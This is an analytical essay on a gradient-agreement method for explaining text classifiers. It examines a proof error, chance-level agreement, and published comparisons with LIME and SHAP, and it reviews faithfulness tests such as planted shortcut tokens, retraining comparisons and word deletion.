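For ℓ = 26,000 and m = 100, the right-hand side is about 4 × 10⁻²², so a dot product this large would practically never occur.

The proof contains an error that changes this number a great deal. The correction below is a new check that doesn't come from the paper or any later publication. Each off-manifold part is a sum of frozen weight vectors ŵᵢ over the active neurons, each multiplied by an output weight of 1/√m or −1/√m. The proof factors the size of the output weights out of both sums and leaves their signs inside. This should put a factor of 1/√m · 1/√m = 1/m in front of the dot product, but the proof has 1/m². The correct dot product is therefore m times its value in the proof.

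With the right factor, the lemma that the proof relies on gives a different bound. If k₁ and k₂ neurons are active in the two networks, it is

e^(−ℓ/16) + 2e^(−m²/(2k₁k₂))

When half the neurons are active in each network, the second term is 2e⁻² ≈ 0.27, however large ℓ and m are. The true probability is smaller than this bound but not negligible. The dot product is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √ℓ/(2d), so it exceeds the theorem's threshold of 2.83 standard deviations, in either direction, about 0.5% of the time.

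Smaller output weights would not fix the theorem. Weights of size 1/m would make the factor 1/m² correct, but the off-manifold part of the gradient would then shrink as the network grew wider, which contradicts the premise that off-manifold gradients are long.

The method uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so the missing factor cancels out. Melamed and Caruana derive a corollary that the cosine between g̃₁ and g̃₂ is at most of order 1/√ℓ, except with a probability that falls exponentially as the number of dimensions and neurons grows. This claim is also too strong, because in the two-layer setting g̃₁ and g̃₂ point in independent, uniformly random directions in ℓ dimensions. For large ℓ, their cosine multiplied by √ℓ is close to a standard normal variable, so its absolute value exceeds 1/√ℓ about 32% of the time, 2/√ℓ about 4.6% of the time and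 3/√ℓ about 0.3% of the time. These percentages hardly change as ℓ grows, so no fixed multiple of 1/√ℓ makes the exceptions exponentially rare.

The qualitative claim survives if the cut-off for the cosine stays fixed while ℓ grows. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1,

P(|cos(g̃₁, g̃₂)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²ℓ/2)

With ℓ = 26,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Two unrelated off-manifold gradients for a whole text are therefore almost exactly at right angles, as Melamed and Caruana wanted to show.

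The theorem still doesn't fully justify the algorithm. It doesn't cover the on-manifold parts, so it doesn't show that they agree. The classifier in the IMDB experiment is an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and applies the same weights at every position, so the argument about frozen weights doesn't directly apply. The algorithm also computes a separate cosine for each word, in 64 dimensions instead of 26,000. For ℓ = 64 and ε = 0.05, the bound above is greater than 1, so it excludes nothing.

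### How much agreement chance produces

Two random directions in 64 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Averaging over several copies reduces the spread but leaves the mean at 0.10. The algorithm then picks the highest scores from the whole text, which favours words that score well by luck.

The table shows what to expect in a 230-word text if each word's gradient is unrelated to that word's gradients in the copies. The last column is for a variant that averages the signed cosines.

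| Retrained copies | Standard deviation of one word's score | Highest of 230 scores | Highest of 230, with signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.033 | about 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Melamed and Caruana don't appear to report how many copies they used, saying only that the method requires training "a few extra times". They also publish the highlighted words without their agreement scores. A score of 0.18 would be unremarkable with 5 copies but very unlikely to arise by chance with 20, so readers can't tell how far the agreement on the highlighted words exceeds chance.

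The algorithm returns k words even if none has a meaningful score. With 5 copies and 230 unrelated words, the top ten would score between about 0.16 and 0.2 and would look just like a real explanation.

We can interpret a higher score by modeling each network's gradient for a word as a part common to all the networks plus a random part at right angles to it. If the random parts all have the same length, the cosine between two networks' gradients is about equal to the common part's share of the squared length. A score of 0.5 then means about half the squared length is common. A word with a common share of 20% would score about 0.2. With 5 copies, that would be hard to distinguish from the unrelated word that scores highest by chance, but with 20 copies it would usually stand out.

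Keeping the signs of the cosines makes this easier. Unrelated gradients then average 0 instead of 0.10, because their positive and negative cosines cancel, while gradients that agree keep their positive scores. With 20 copies, the highest score among unrelated words falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Melamed and Caruana don't explain why they take absolute values, and there is no obvious reason to if every copy has the same output for the same label.

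These figures assume that random gradients are equally likely to point in any direction in the 64-dimensional space. In a real network they may favour a few directions, which would raise the agreement expected by chance. The user can measure this chance level by comparing each word's gradient in the explained classifier with the gradients of other words in the copies. If the gradient for "poor" matches the copies' gradients for "poor" no better than their gradients for "gets", the score reflects a general direction that the networks share for the whole text, rather than anything specific to "poor".

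### Agreement for other reasons

The method treats agreement between retrained copies of the classifier as a sign that a gradient lies along the data, but the copies can agree on a gradient that points away from the data or disagree on one that lies along it.

Retrained copies can agree on a wrong off-manifold slope if something other than their starting weights determines it. In the earlier regression on the curve y = κx², for example, the curvature fixed the off-manifold slope at 24 instead of the true 4, so every exact solution gives 24. Comparing more copies can't reveal this kind of error. One has to test the classifier on real texts with the word changed or removed.

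Networks of the same design can also share biases, such as reacting more to words at certain positions. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to separate ten-word sentences that contain "John" from sentences in which a random word replaces it. Sentences in the second class contain no word that marks their label, yet the copies' word scores for them still correlated at about 0.7 with the average over the other copies, where random scores would give about 0. The highest scores tended to be near the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. These scores came from relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the words, so gradients may behave differently. *Explanation Bias is a Product*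 (2025) reports systematic preferences for certain words and positions across models trained with different random seeds, beyond what random noise would explain. A user can check for such biases by seeing whether the highlights fall at the same positions in unrelated texts.

The absolute value creates another kind of false agreement. In the invented example, "plot" gets a perfect score even though both copies react to it in exactly the opposite direction to the explained classifier.

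This matters most when a word has few off-manifold dimensions. If it has only one, every off-manifold gradient is a multiple of the same vector, so two unrelated ones have a cosine of either 1 or −1. The absolute value is always 1, so the score is highest for the gradients that the method should remove. The average absolute cosine between unrelated gradients is 0.64 with 2 off-manifold dimensions, 0.42 with 4 and 0.20 with 16. The word vectors at a single position probably fill most or all of their 64 dimensions, so having few or no off-manifold dimensions may be normal for text. The problem is visible in the signed cosines, which switch between positive and negative from one copy to the next. If a word has no off-manifold dimensions at all, the method can't separate on-manifold from off-manifold gradients, and the score only measures how reproducible the word's gradient is.

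Another problem is that the gradients of copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may agree because of weights the copies inherited, if fine-tuning hardly changes those weights. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell opinion articles from news. The random seed affected only the starting weights of the small classification layers at the end, the order of the training texts, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All other weights started from the same pretrained values. Even so, the copies' relevance scores often differed considerably, which shows that the new layers and the order of training can matter a lot.

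Pretraining each copy separately would make the starting weights independent, but each copy would then have its own word vectors, so the cosines in step 4 would be meaningless. For pretrained models, one would have to either keep the same word vectors fixed across the separate pretraining runs or compare the effects of word replacements instead.

### Important words that the method removes

A word can also lie along the data and still get a low score. If "poor" and "impossible" nearly always appear together, one copy may learn to rely on the first and another on the second. In a copy that does not rely on "poor", the word's gradient is short and may point anywhere, which lowers the average cosine even though the classifier being explained relies on the word. This is easier to see in the separate cosines than in their average. For example, three cosines near 0.9 and two near 0 suggest that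 the copies have found different solutions, whereas five cosines near 0.5 suggest that every copy has learned part of the same solution.

Something similar happens when only the explained classifier has learned to rely on a word. Suppose that, through an accident of training, it treats "Seagal" as strong evidence for a negative review and none of the copies do. The word's gradient then doesn't agree with the copies' gradients, so the method drops the word even though it explains why this classifier called the review negative. The copies show what the training procedure usually produces, but a faithful explanation has to describe the classifier that made the decision. To catch such cases, the user can delete each word with a long gradient and low agreement, run the classifier again, and see whether the output changes much.

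The norm threshold can remove a decisive word even when every copy agrees about it, as it does with "worse" in the example. A word that determines the label may well have a long gradient, because changing it changes the output. This step is hard to justify even on the method's own premises, because Melamed and Caruana expect off-manifold gradients to be both long and in poor agreement with the copies, yet step 3 removes long gradients before step 4 can measure their agreement. Computing agreement scores for the removed words as well takes almost no extra time. If many of them have high scores, the threshold is probably discarding good evidence.

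Melamed and Caruana filter out negligible gradient norms in their histograms, but their algorithm sets no minimum norm. It ranks words by cosine, which ignores length, so a word that barely affects the classifier's output can come first, as "plot" does. Printing the norm beside each highlighted word would reveal such cases.

One could avoid several of these problems by multiplying a word's gradient norm by its average signed cosine. In the example, this gives 0.83 for "worse", 0.31 for "poor", 0.11 for "gets" and −0.02 for "plot". This score needs no threshold, and words with negligible gradients can't rank high. It would still miss a word that only the explained classifier relies on and give high values to agreement that doesn't come from the data. Nobody appears to have tested such a score.

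### Training cost and later work

Training the copies takes the most computation, but it happens only once per classifier. Each explanation then takes t + 1 gradient computations, one for the explained classifier and one for each copy. Melamed and Caruana say this suits companies whose training procedure runs smoothly and is hard to change, since these companies only need to repeat it. For IMDB, Melamed and Caruana trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training texts.

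For a pretrained model, retraining time depends on how much of the training one repeats. Bogaert and colleagues report fine-tuning CamemBERT for two epochs, at 4 minutes per epoch on a single graphics card. At that speed, 5 copies take 40 minutes and 20 take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The model has 110 million weights, so storing 20 copies at 4 bytes per weight requires about 9 gigabytes. Bogaert and colleagues list 13 days for pretraining, so pretraining 20 copies separately would take 260 days if they ran one after another.

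Retraining may also be impossible for someone outside the organisation that built the classifier. An auditor who receives only the finished model can compute gradients from its weights, but would need the developer to supply the training texts and settings to make comparable copies.

Melamed and Caruana presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on explainable AI and posted the paper's only version in November 2023. No later work appears to have applied the method to other classifiers or tested it independently. Their evidence comes from the two classifiers, for film reviews and PowerShell scripts, with one published example from each.

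## The published comparison with gradient-norm highlights

For one film review and one PowerShell script, Melamed and Caruana compared their method's top ten words with the ten words that had the largest gradient norms and with the highlights from LIME and SHAP. They call the results "outstanding".

### One film review and one script

The film review, the complaint about Steven Seagal, has 84 words, so ten highlights cover about an eighth of it. The classifier is an LSTM trained for 50 epochs, with its design and settings taken from a public notebook.

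The short script downloads and runs another program. It first chooses the encryption protocol for network connections. It then downloads a text file, decodes it from Base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data in ordinary characters), decrypts the result with a short key, and passes it to Invoke-Expression, a command that runs text as code. The script came from an industrial dataset, and Melamed and Caruana don't describe the design of the classifier that flagged it, so outsiders can't repeat this half of the comparison.

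| Method | Film review | PowerShell script |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Words that are neutral even in context | The first few tokens, which set up network security |
| LIME | "gets" and "getting" with opposite signs; "plot" and "acting" as negative, but not "action" | Neutral code and standard file names |
| SHAP | Mostly neutral words | Standard placeholder words, a hyphen, a dot and neutral words |
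| Melamed and Caruana's method | Words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot" | "URI", "Convert", "FromBase64String", "UTF8" and "Invoke-Expression" |

Melamed and Caruana justify their highlights for the script by what the code does. The URI is the address of the downloaded file, the next three terms help turn the file into a runnable script, and Invoke-Expression runs it. Melamed and Caruana conclude that "this is an excellent explanation".

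They judged all these highlights by eye and didn't always apply the same standard. They give "impossible plot" as an example of what their method gets right, yet they count LIME's highlight on "plot" as a mistake because the word is neutral. Someone who accepts "plot" as part of a negative phrase should accept it from both methods.

Studies such as *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, score plausibility and faithfulness separately, but Melamed and Caruana measure neither. They also don't report the accuracy of the explained classifiers or their retrained copies, so readers can't tell whether the copies learned the task well enough for their agreement to be informative.

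### Why the two lists must differ

The norm threshold automatically produces much of the striking contrast between the gradient-norm list and the new method's list. The new method discards every word whose gradient norm exceeds the threshold, so if ten or more words exceed it, the two lists can't share any words. If only seven exceed it, the norm list contains those seven and three others, so the lists can share at most three.

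Melamed and Caruana describe a pattern for IMDB in which most norms are apparently above the threshold. If the Seagal review follows this pattern, far more than ten of its 84 words exceed the threshold. Ten words drawn at random from the rest would then also share no words with the norm list.

The threshold also means that the classifier's output is less sensitive to small changes in "poor" or "impossible" than to small changes in any word the method discarded. Melamed and Caruana would answer that the larger gradients are mostly off-manifold and therefore misleading. But the published highlights are also consistent with a classifier that simply relies less on "poor" and "impossible".

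Because Melamed and Caruana always apply the threshold and the agreement score together, we can't tell which step produces the sentiment words. Two further rankings of the same review would help, and neither needs more training:

- Rank all 84 words by agreement score, without a threshold. If "poor" and "impossible" still come out on top, the threshold isn't needed to find them.
- Apply the threshold, then rank the remaining words by gradient norm. If "poor" and "impossible" come out on top here, the retrained copies aren't needed.

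### Could the sentiment words be luck?

The comparison uses only one review, so the method might have highlighted negative phrases by chance. By a generous count, 14 of the review's 84 words belong to such phrases: "less", "moralising", "worse movie", "no action", "poor story line", "impossible plot", a second "worse" and "cheeziest endings". Ten words picked at random would include 1.7 of these 14 on average, and four or more about 6% of the time.

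Melamed and Caruana name two phrases totaling four words and describe their highlights in general as clearly negative. Random selection would take six or more of the ten from the phrases above about once in 900 tries, so the method probably does better than chance.

They don't explain how they chose the review, which also matters. If a random method highlighted 12 reviews and someone published the best-looking one, that review would have four or more hits about half the time, but rarely six or more.

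Even if luck is ruled out, the agreement score is another reason to expect sentiment words in the highlights. Words like "poor" predict a negative label throughout the training data, so every copy of the classifier will probably learn to react to them similarly. The score would then favour these words in most negative reviews, even when the explained classifier labelled the review for some other reason.

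A wrongly classified review would be a better test. If the classifier had labeled the Seagal review positive, an explanation that highlighted "poor" and "impossible" would be hard to defend. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanation methods should work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, but the classifier got both published examples right.

### Neutral words that decide the label

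The paper's case against gradient norms, LIME and SHAP is that the words they highlight look neutral. But classifiers often rely on words that people would consider neutral. The Seagal review ends, "On a scale of 1 to 10, this one gets a 1", and the classifier may well rely on the words in that rating.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, found that a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa relied heavily on such ratings. Their method searches for small, fluent edits that change the classifier's label. In one review, it changed "7/10" to "4/10", and the label switched from positive to negative although the rest of the text was full of praise.

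They then looked at 902 reviews where changing at most 5% of the words switched the label. To make a review positive, the edits unusually often removed "4/10", "ridiculous" and "horrible" and inserted "10" and "excellent", so this classifier seems to have used both ratings and sentiment words.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) measured how much ratings matter. They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 IMDB reviews and changed the rating in each of 100 test reviews that contained one.

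| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9% |
| Subtracted from 10, so that 1 becomes 9 | 34% |
| Set to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

Without the rating, the classifier usually reached the same label from the rest of the text. But when the rating conflicted with the rest of the text, the classifier followed the rating in about a third of the reviews. In the original reviews, the plain gradient ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens 64% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a random ranking.

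The LSTM may behave differently from these two larger, pretrained classifiers. Its input may not even include the ratings, because some preprocessing removes digits, and Melamed and Caruana don't say whether theirs did. If the digits remained, LIME's highlight on "gets" may be more sensible than it looks. The last sentence contains "1" twice and "10" once, and only the surrounding words show which number is the rating. An LSTM processes text in order, so it could learn that a number soon after "gets" is usually a rating. The word "gets" would then matter to the label, even though Melamed and Caruana call it neutral.

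*Towards a science of human stories* (2017) reports that a simple film-review classifier trained on word counts relied heavily on actors' names. If Seagal's films mostly get bad reviews in the training data, a classifier could treat "Seagal" as evidence for a negative label. A person looking for words of criticism would call a highlight on the name a mistake.

Other text classifiers behave similarly. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of models that are meant to recognise arguments but overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics.

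In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise defending an explanation method with examples that match human understanding. To show how differently from people a model can work, they trained one on a multiple-choice reading test and then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before for 64% of the items. People need the question to choose an answer, so they would expect a good explanation to highlight it, but for many of these items that highlight would probably be wrong.

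Ju and colleagues don't entirely dismiss agreement with human judgement. A gradient method doesn't use a list of negative words, so if its highlights match human judgement, the match must come from what the networks learned. That's a fair point in favour of Melamed and Caruana's method. But their highlights depend on several networks, so some of the match may come from the copies rather than the classifier that labelled the review.

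### Commands that harmless scripts also use

The detector may not have used the highlighted commands to recognise the PowerShell script. The highlights look convincing because the script couldn't work without those commands. But Fetterman (2026) notes in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* that harmless administrative scripts can also contain FromBase64String, Invoke-WebRequest (which downloads the file here) and IEX (short for Invoke-Expression). These commands may still be more common in malicious scripts, and their combination may be more suspicious than any one of them.

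The same reasoning applies to the network set-up at the top of the script, which Melamed and Caruana say the norm method highlighted by mistake. Choosing an encryption protocol is harmless in itself, but a script may need to do it before downloading its payload. If the malicious scripts in the training data did this more often than the harmless ones, the detector could have learned to treat it as evidence that a script is malicious.

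LIME and SHAP also highlighted some of the placeholders, a fixed set of standard words that Melamed and Caruana substituted for private user information before training. Melamed and Caruana consider these highlights a mistake, and they would be if the placeholders were equally common in both classes. But if one class contained more private information than the other, the placeholders would help to predict the label, and the highlights would have revealed a flaw in the training data that the developers would want to know about. Counting the placeholders in each class would show whether the detector could have learned this shortcut.

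LIME and SHAP also picked a few of the words with the largest gradient norms, in both the review and the script. Melamed and Caruana suggest that these two methods are also biased towards off-manifold directions. They say this can be shown in simple cases, but don't give the analysis. The idea is reasonable, since deleting random words produces texts that nobody would write. But deleting a whole word is quite different from slightly changing its vector, so if both changes point to the same word, the classifier may really depend on it.

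### Highlights for security analysts

Melamed and Caruana have in mind an analyst at an organisation whose computers run huge numbers of script lines. When an alert comes in, the analyst needs to know which part of the script to read. Highlights on the download address and on the command that runs the downloaded code show the analyst the dangerous part, while highlights on a hyphen, a dot or a placeholder are little help. The method needs only repeated training to produce the useful highlights.

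For this purpose, the highlights don't have to be faithful, because the analyst can read the marked code and decide whether it is dangerous, whatever made the detector flag it. To justify this use of the method, we would want to know how often its highlights contain the harmful code and whether they save analysts time, and we can't learn either from a single script.

Melamed and Caruana also want explanations that help engineers fix the detector, and for that the highlights do have to be faithful. Their example is a malicious loop whose variables are called "$harmful_item" and "$harmful_set". If the detector recognises the script by these names, an attacker can get past it by renaming the variables. A faithful explanation would highlight the names, even though they have no effect on what the code does. An explanation that highlighted the harmful commands instead would look better but hide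 the weakness.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a similar danger in court. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may believe the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They say this may be the worst case, because the explanation has legal consequences.

The two examples are a reason to try the method, because on these texts it found words that a person would find more useful than those from gradient norms, LIME or SHAP. But they aren't evidence that the classifiers used those words, or that the words with large gradients were irrelevant. An engineer can check whether a detector depends on "$harmful_item" by renaming the variable and running the detector again.

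## Testing word explanations on a classifier

To test whether a correction improves on the gradient norm, we need texts where we know which words the classifier used, or a way to measure how much it depends on particular words. A highlight that looks right on one review isn't enough. Researchers have planted words that decide the label, compared retrained classifiers with untrained ones, and deleted the highlighted words.

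### Planting a word that decides the label

Bastings and colleagues build the right answer into the training data. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a rule for the classifier to learn, such as "the label is 1 if the token #1 appears".
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, set the labels by the rule, and add these texts to the training data. Build a test set in which every text follows the rule.
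3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier learned the rule.
5. Rank the words of each test text with every explanation method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger. In step 4, the classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly. Those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

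Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 or #1 sets the label.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 sets the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first sets the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged. This teaches the classifier that one token alone doesn't indicate the label. It also makes the tokens a regular part of the data, so texts containing them are less likely to lie off the manifold.

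The experiment uses two measures of success. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring words. Mean rank is the average number of words one has to go down the list to find all the planted tokens. For example, if the planted tokens are "#0" and "#1" and a method ranks the words of a text as "#1, boring, the, #0", then k is 2 and the precision is 0.5 because only one planted token is in the top two. The rank is 4 because the second planted token is the fourth word in the list.

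The table gives the precision on IMDB reviews for BERT and for a bidirectional LSTM. Integrated gradients used the mask token as its baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
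| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A random ranking of a 200-word review would score 0.005 on single tokens and 0.01 on pairs, so even the worst entries are far above chance.

On BERT, the plain L2 norm matched or beat every other method in the table. This is some evidence against the claim that gradient norms mostly reflect directions unrelated to the label. On the LSTM, which is closer to Melamed and Caruana's film-review classifier, the norm identified single-token shortcuts perfectly but found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have residual connections, which add each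 layer's input to its output.

The norm doesn't always find single tokens on an LSTM either. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, its precision was only 0.37, although the planted token was usually close to the top, with a mean rank of 2. For the two-token shortcuts on the same dataset, the mean ranks were 26 and 13, compared with the best possible value of 2 for BERT.

For ordered pairs on the LSTM, the L2 norm of the gradient found 52% of the planted tokens, while gradient times input found 81%. Both scores summarise the same gradients, so the gradients held information about the tokens that the norm lost. We would expect this if off-manifold parts of the gradients were inflating the norms for other words, since those parts should have little effect on gradient times input. But gradient times input did worse than the norm on tokens in context, and much worse on BERT for all three shortcuts,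 so off-manifold gradients can't explain the whole pattern.

A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut could also mean that the classifier learned a simpler rule than the intended one. An LSTM that used only the first token of an ordered pair would still label every planted test text correctly, so step 4 would not detect the problem. The norm would then be correct to leave out the other token. The score of 0.81 for gradient times input makes this unlikely. An average that high requires both tokens to be in the top two in at least 62% of the texts, and a token that the LSTM did not use would rarely rank that high.

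Bastings and colleagues took all these figures from a single training run of each classifier. The figures don't show how much the precision would vary if someone retrained the same network, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Newer models and weaker shortcuts

Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as a special token that always sets the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) therefore planted actors' names in IMDB reviews, varied how often they appeared, and trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts from the reviews. When planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training texts, inserting the name linked to negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the classifier got every review with a misleading name wrong. Names that each appeared in just 0.1% of the training texts and matched the label only 80% of the time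 still lowered accuracy by 4%.

To test explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues put either the planted name or a random name into the same review and compared the two scores. LIME separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. A new method that traces the label back through individual attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, also did better than integrated gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test the gradient norm.

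Other recent studies reach different conclusions. *Pando* (2026) tests whether interpretability methods help predict the behaviour of 720 fine-tuned models, and reports that only gradient-based attribution methods consistently did. *GrAInS* (2025) uses token scores to decide how to change a model's internal activations to steer its output. It reports that integrated gradients gave more reliable scores than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, both for language models and for models that also take images.

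*Explanation Bias is a Product* gives a reason for caution about plain gradients. It trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, a fair method should pick its top token equally often from each position. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient differed most from the other methods in which positions it picked. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, its distance from an even spread was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other five methods scored between 0.07 and 0.36. But for the same model on sequences of varied punctuation, the plain gradient's distance was only 0.05.

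We can't tell from these results whether the L2 norm would find planted shortcuts in newer classifiers as well as it did in BERT, because the results depend too much on the model, the data and the task.

### Retrained and untrained classifiers

We might expect two classifiers that give the same answers to have matching explanations, and we would expect a trained classifier's explanations to differ from an untrained one's. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested both expectations in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, using four text datasets and four pretrained networks: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each.

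They compared the top quarter of the words from each explanation using the Jaccard score, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 25 words and 20 are on both, the lists contain 30 different words and the score is 20/30, or 67%. Two randomly chosen quarters of a text's words would score about 14%.

In one example with a low score, two BERT classifiers labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The top six tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def" for the other. Of the ten distinct tokens, only "at" and "yarn" are on both lists, so the score is 2/10, or 20%.

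The table gives the averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and network. The gradient methods use the L2 norm.

| Method | Two training runs | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With the plain gradient, the words highlighted for a trained classifier were as similar to those for an untrained classifier as to those for a retrained copy. Only SHAP gave roughly the result we would expect, with greater similarity between the two trained classifiers. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the gradient norm hardly reflects what the classifier learned about the labels.

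The experiment's set-up could also explain the result. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the pretrained network (the encoder), and in training they adjusted either none or only the last two of the encoder's layers. The "untrained" classifier was a copy of the trained one with its top layers randomised again, so the two had the same encoder. Two separately trained classifiers could differ in up to two encoder layers as well as in the top layers. When they did, the trained classifier shared more weights with the "untrained" one than with its retrained twin.

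The chain rule shows why a shared encoder can produce similar highlights. A word's gradient is gⱼ = Jⱼᵀh, where Jⱼ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to word j, and h is the gradient of the top layers with respect to the encoder's output. Two classifiers with the same encoder have the same Jⱼ and differ only in h. If the encoder's output is much more sensitive to one word than to another, the first word will usually have the longer gradient in both classifiers.

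An invented encoder has two outputs and two numbers per word. Its derivatives along the two directions are 3 and 0.1 for "yarn", and 0.5 and 0.5 for "movie". Two unrelated sets of top layers have perpendicular vectors, h = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (0.8, −0.6).

| Word | Gradient, first classifier | Gradient, second classifier | Norms | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yarn | (1.8, 0.08) | (2.4, −0.06) | 1.80 and 2.40 | 1.00 |
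| movie | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

Both classifiers rank "yarn" first although their top layers have nothing in common. The cosine for "yarn" is almost 1, so its agreement score would be nearly perfect. If the second set of top layers were (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be −1, but Melamed and Caruana's score would not show the difference because it uses the absolute value. Anyone who uses agreement with fine-tuned models should therefore also compute it for copies with random top layers.

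*How to Probe* (2025) reports that, for image classifiers, how the classification layer is trained affects explanations much more than how the rest of the model is pretrained, even though that layer holds less than 10% of the weights. The encoder may therefore account for only part of the similarity in the text results.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tested models that did not share an encoder. They took ten BERT models pretrained from different random weights, fine-tuned them on the film-review sentences in SST-2, and compared the explanations for all 45 pairs. Explanations from their own method, ALTI, were more alike across the models than those from the gradient methods. They report these results only as plots.

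ALTI tracks how information from each word mixes with the others through BERT's layers, but it leaves out the classifier on top. This could make its explanations more stable, since they can't change with the classifier's decision. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI can't explain the classes separately. They also compare only trained models, so we can't tell how much of the agreement would remain without fine-tuning.

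The models' different word vectors rule out Melamed and Caruana's agreement score here, but not a comparison of word rankings.

Disagreement between runs isn't always a fault. Zafar and colleagues note that several words in a review may support the same label, so two classifiers can rely on different ones.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Deleting words tests an explanation on ordinary texts, without planting words that the explanation should find. Zafar and colleagues deleted words by replacing them with the token for unknown words, starting with the highest-scoring, until the classifier changed its label. The fewer words they had to replace, the better the explanation.

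The table gives the average share of words they had to remove from IMDB reviews for a BERT classifier.

| Order of removal | Trained classifier | Random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 46% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 39% | 49% |
| SHAP | 10% | 9% |
| Random | 58% | 42% |

In a 200-word review, these shares for the trained classifier amount to 92 words by gradient norm, 20 by SHAP and 116 in random order. Gradient norm did better than random order in all 16 combinations of dataset and network. Gradient times input needed 60% of the words on IMDB with BERT, slightly worse than random order.

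In the last column, where the top layers are random, the norm still needed fewer words than the random order, and SHAP needed about as few as before. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a method can do well on this test even when the classifier has learned nothing about film reviews. The method finds words that change this particular classifier's output, as a faithful explanation should, but those words may have no connection with sentiment. Zafar and colleagues recommend measuring the result on an untrained classifier before using the test to judge a method.

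SHAP also has an advantage over the gradient methods here, because it estimates its scores by replacing words with the same unknown-word token that the test uses.

Different tests can rank methods differently. Ferrando and colleagues removed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. For BERT on IMDB, the fall was larger with integrated gradients (0.214) than with the L2 norm (0.192). But the norm was clearly better than integrated gradients on planted two-token shortcuts in the same dataset.

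The main problem is that deletion creates texts nobody would write. A review with 46% of its words replaced by unknown-word tokens probably lies far from the training data, where training doesn't determine the classifier's output. The test may then give an explanation a high score for identifying words that affect the classifier's behaviour off the manifold. A correction designed to remove this information could succeed and still score worse than the raw norm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists off-manifold changes to the input among the common causes of failure in explanation methods.

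One remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts with the words already removed, so that texts with gaps are no longer unusual to it. Bastings and colleagues cite a study that tested explanations of LSTMs by repeatedly removing words and found that a method's performance depends on the task. But retraining produces a different classifier. If "poor" is removed from every review, the new classifier can learn to use "worse" instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall even if the old classifier relied on "poor".

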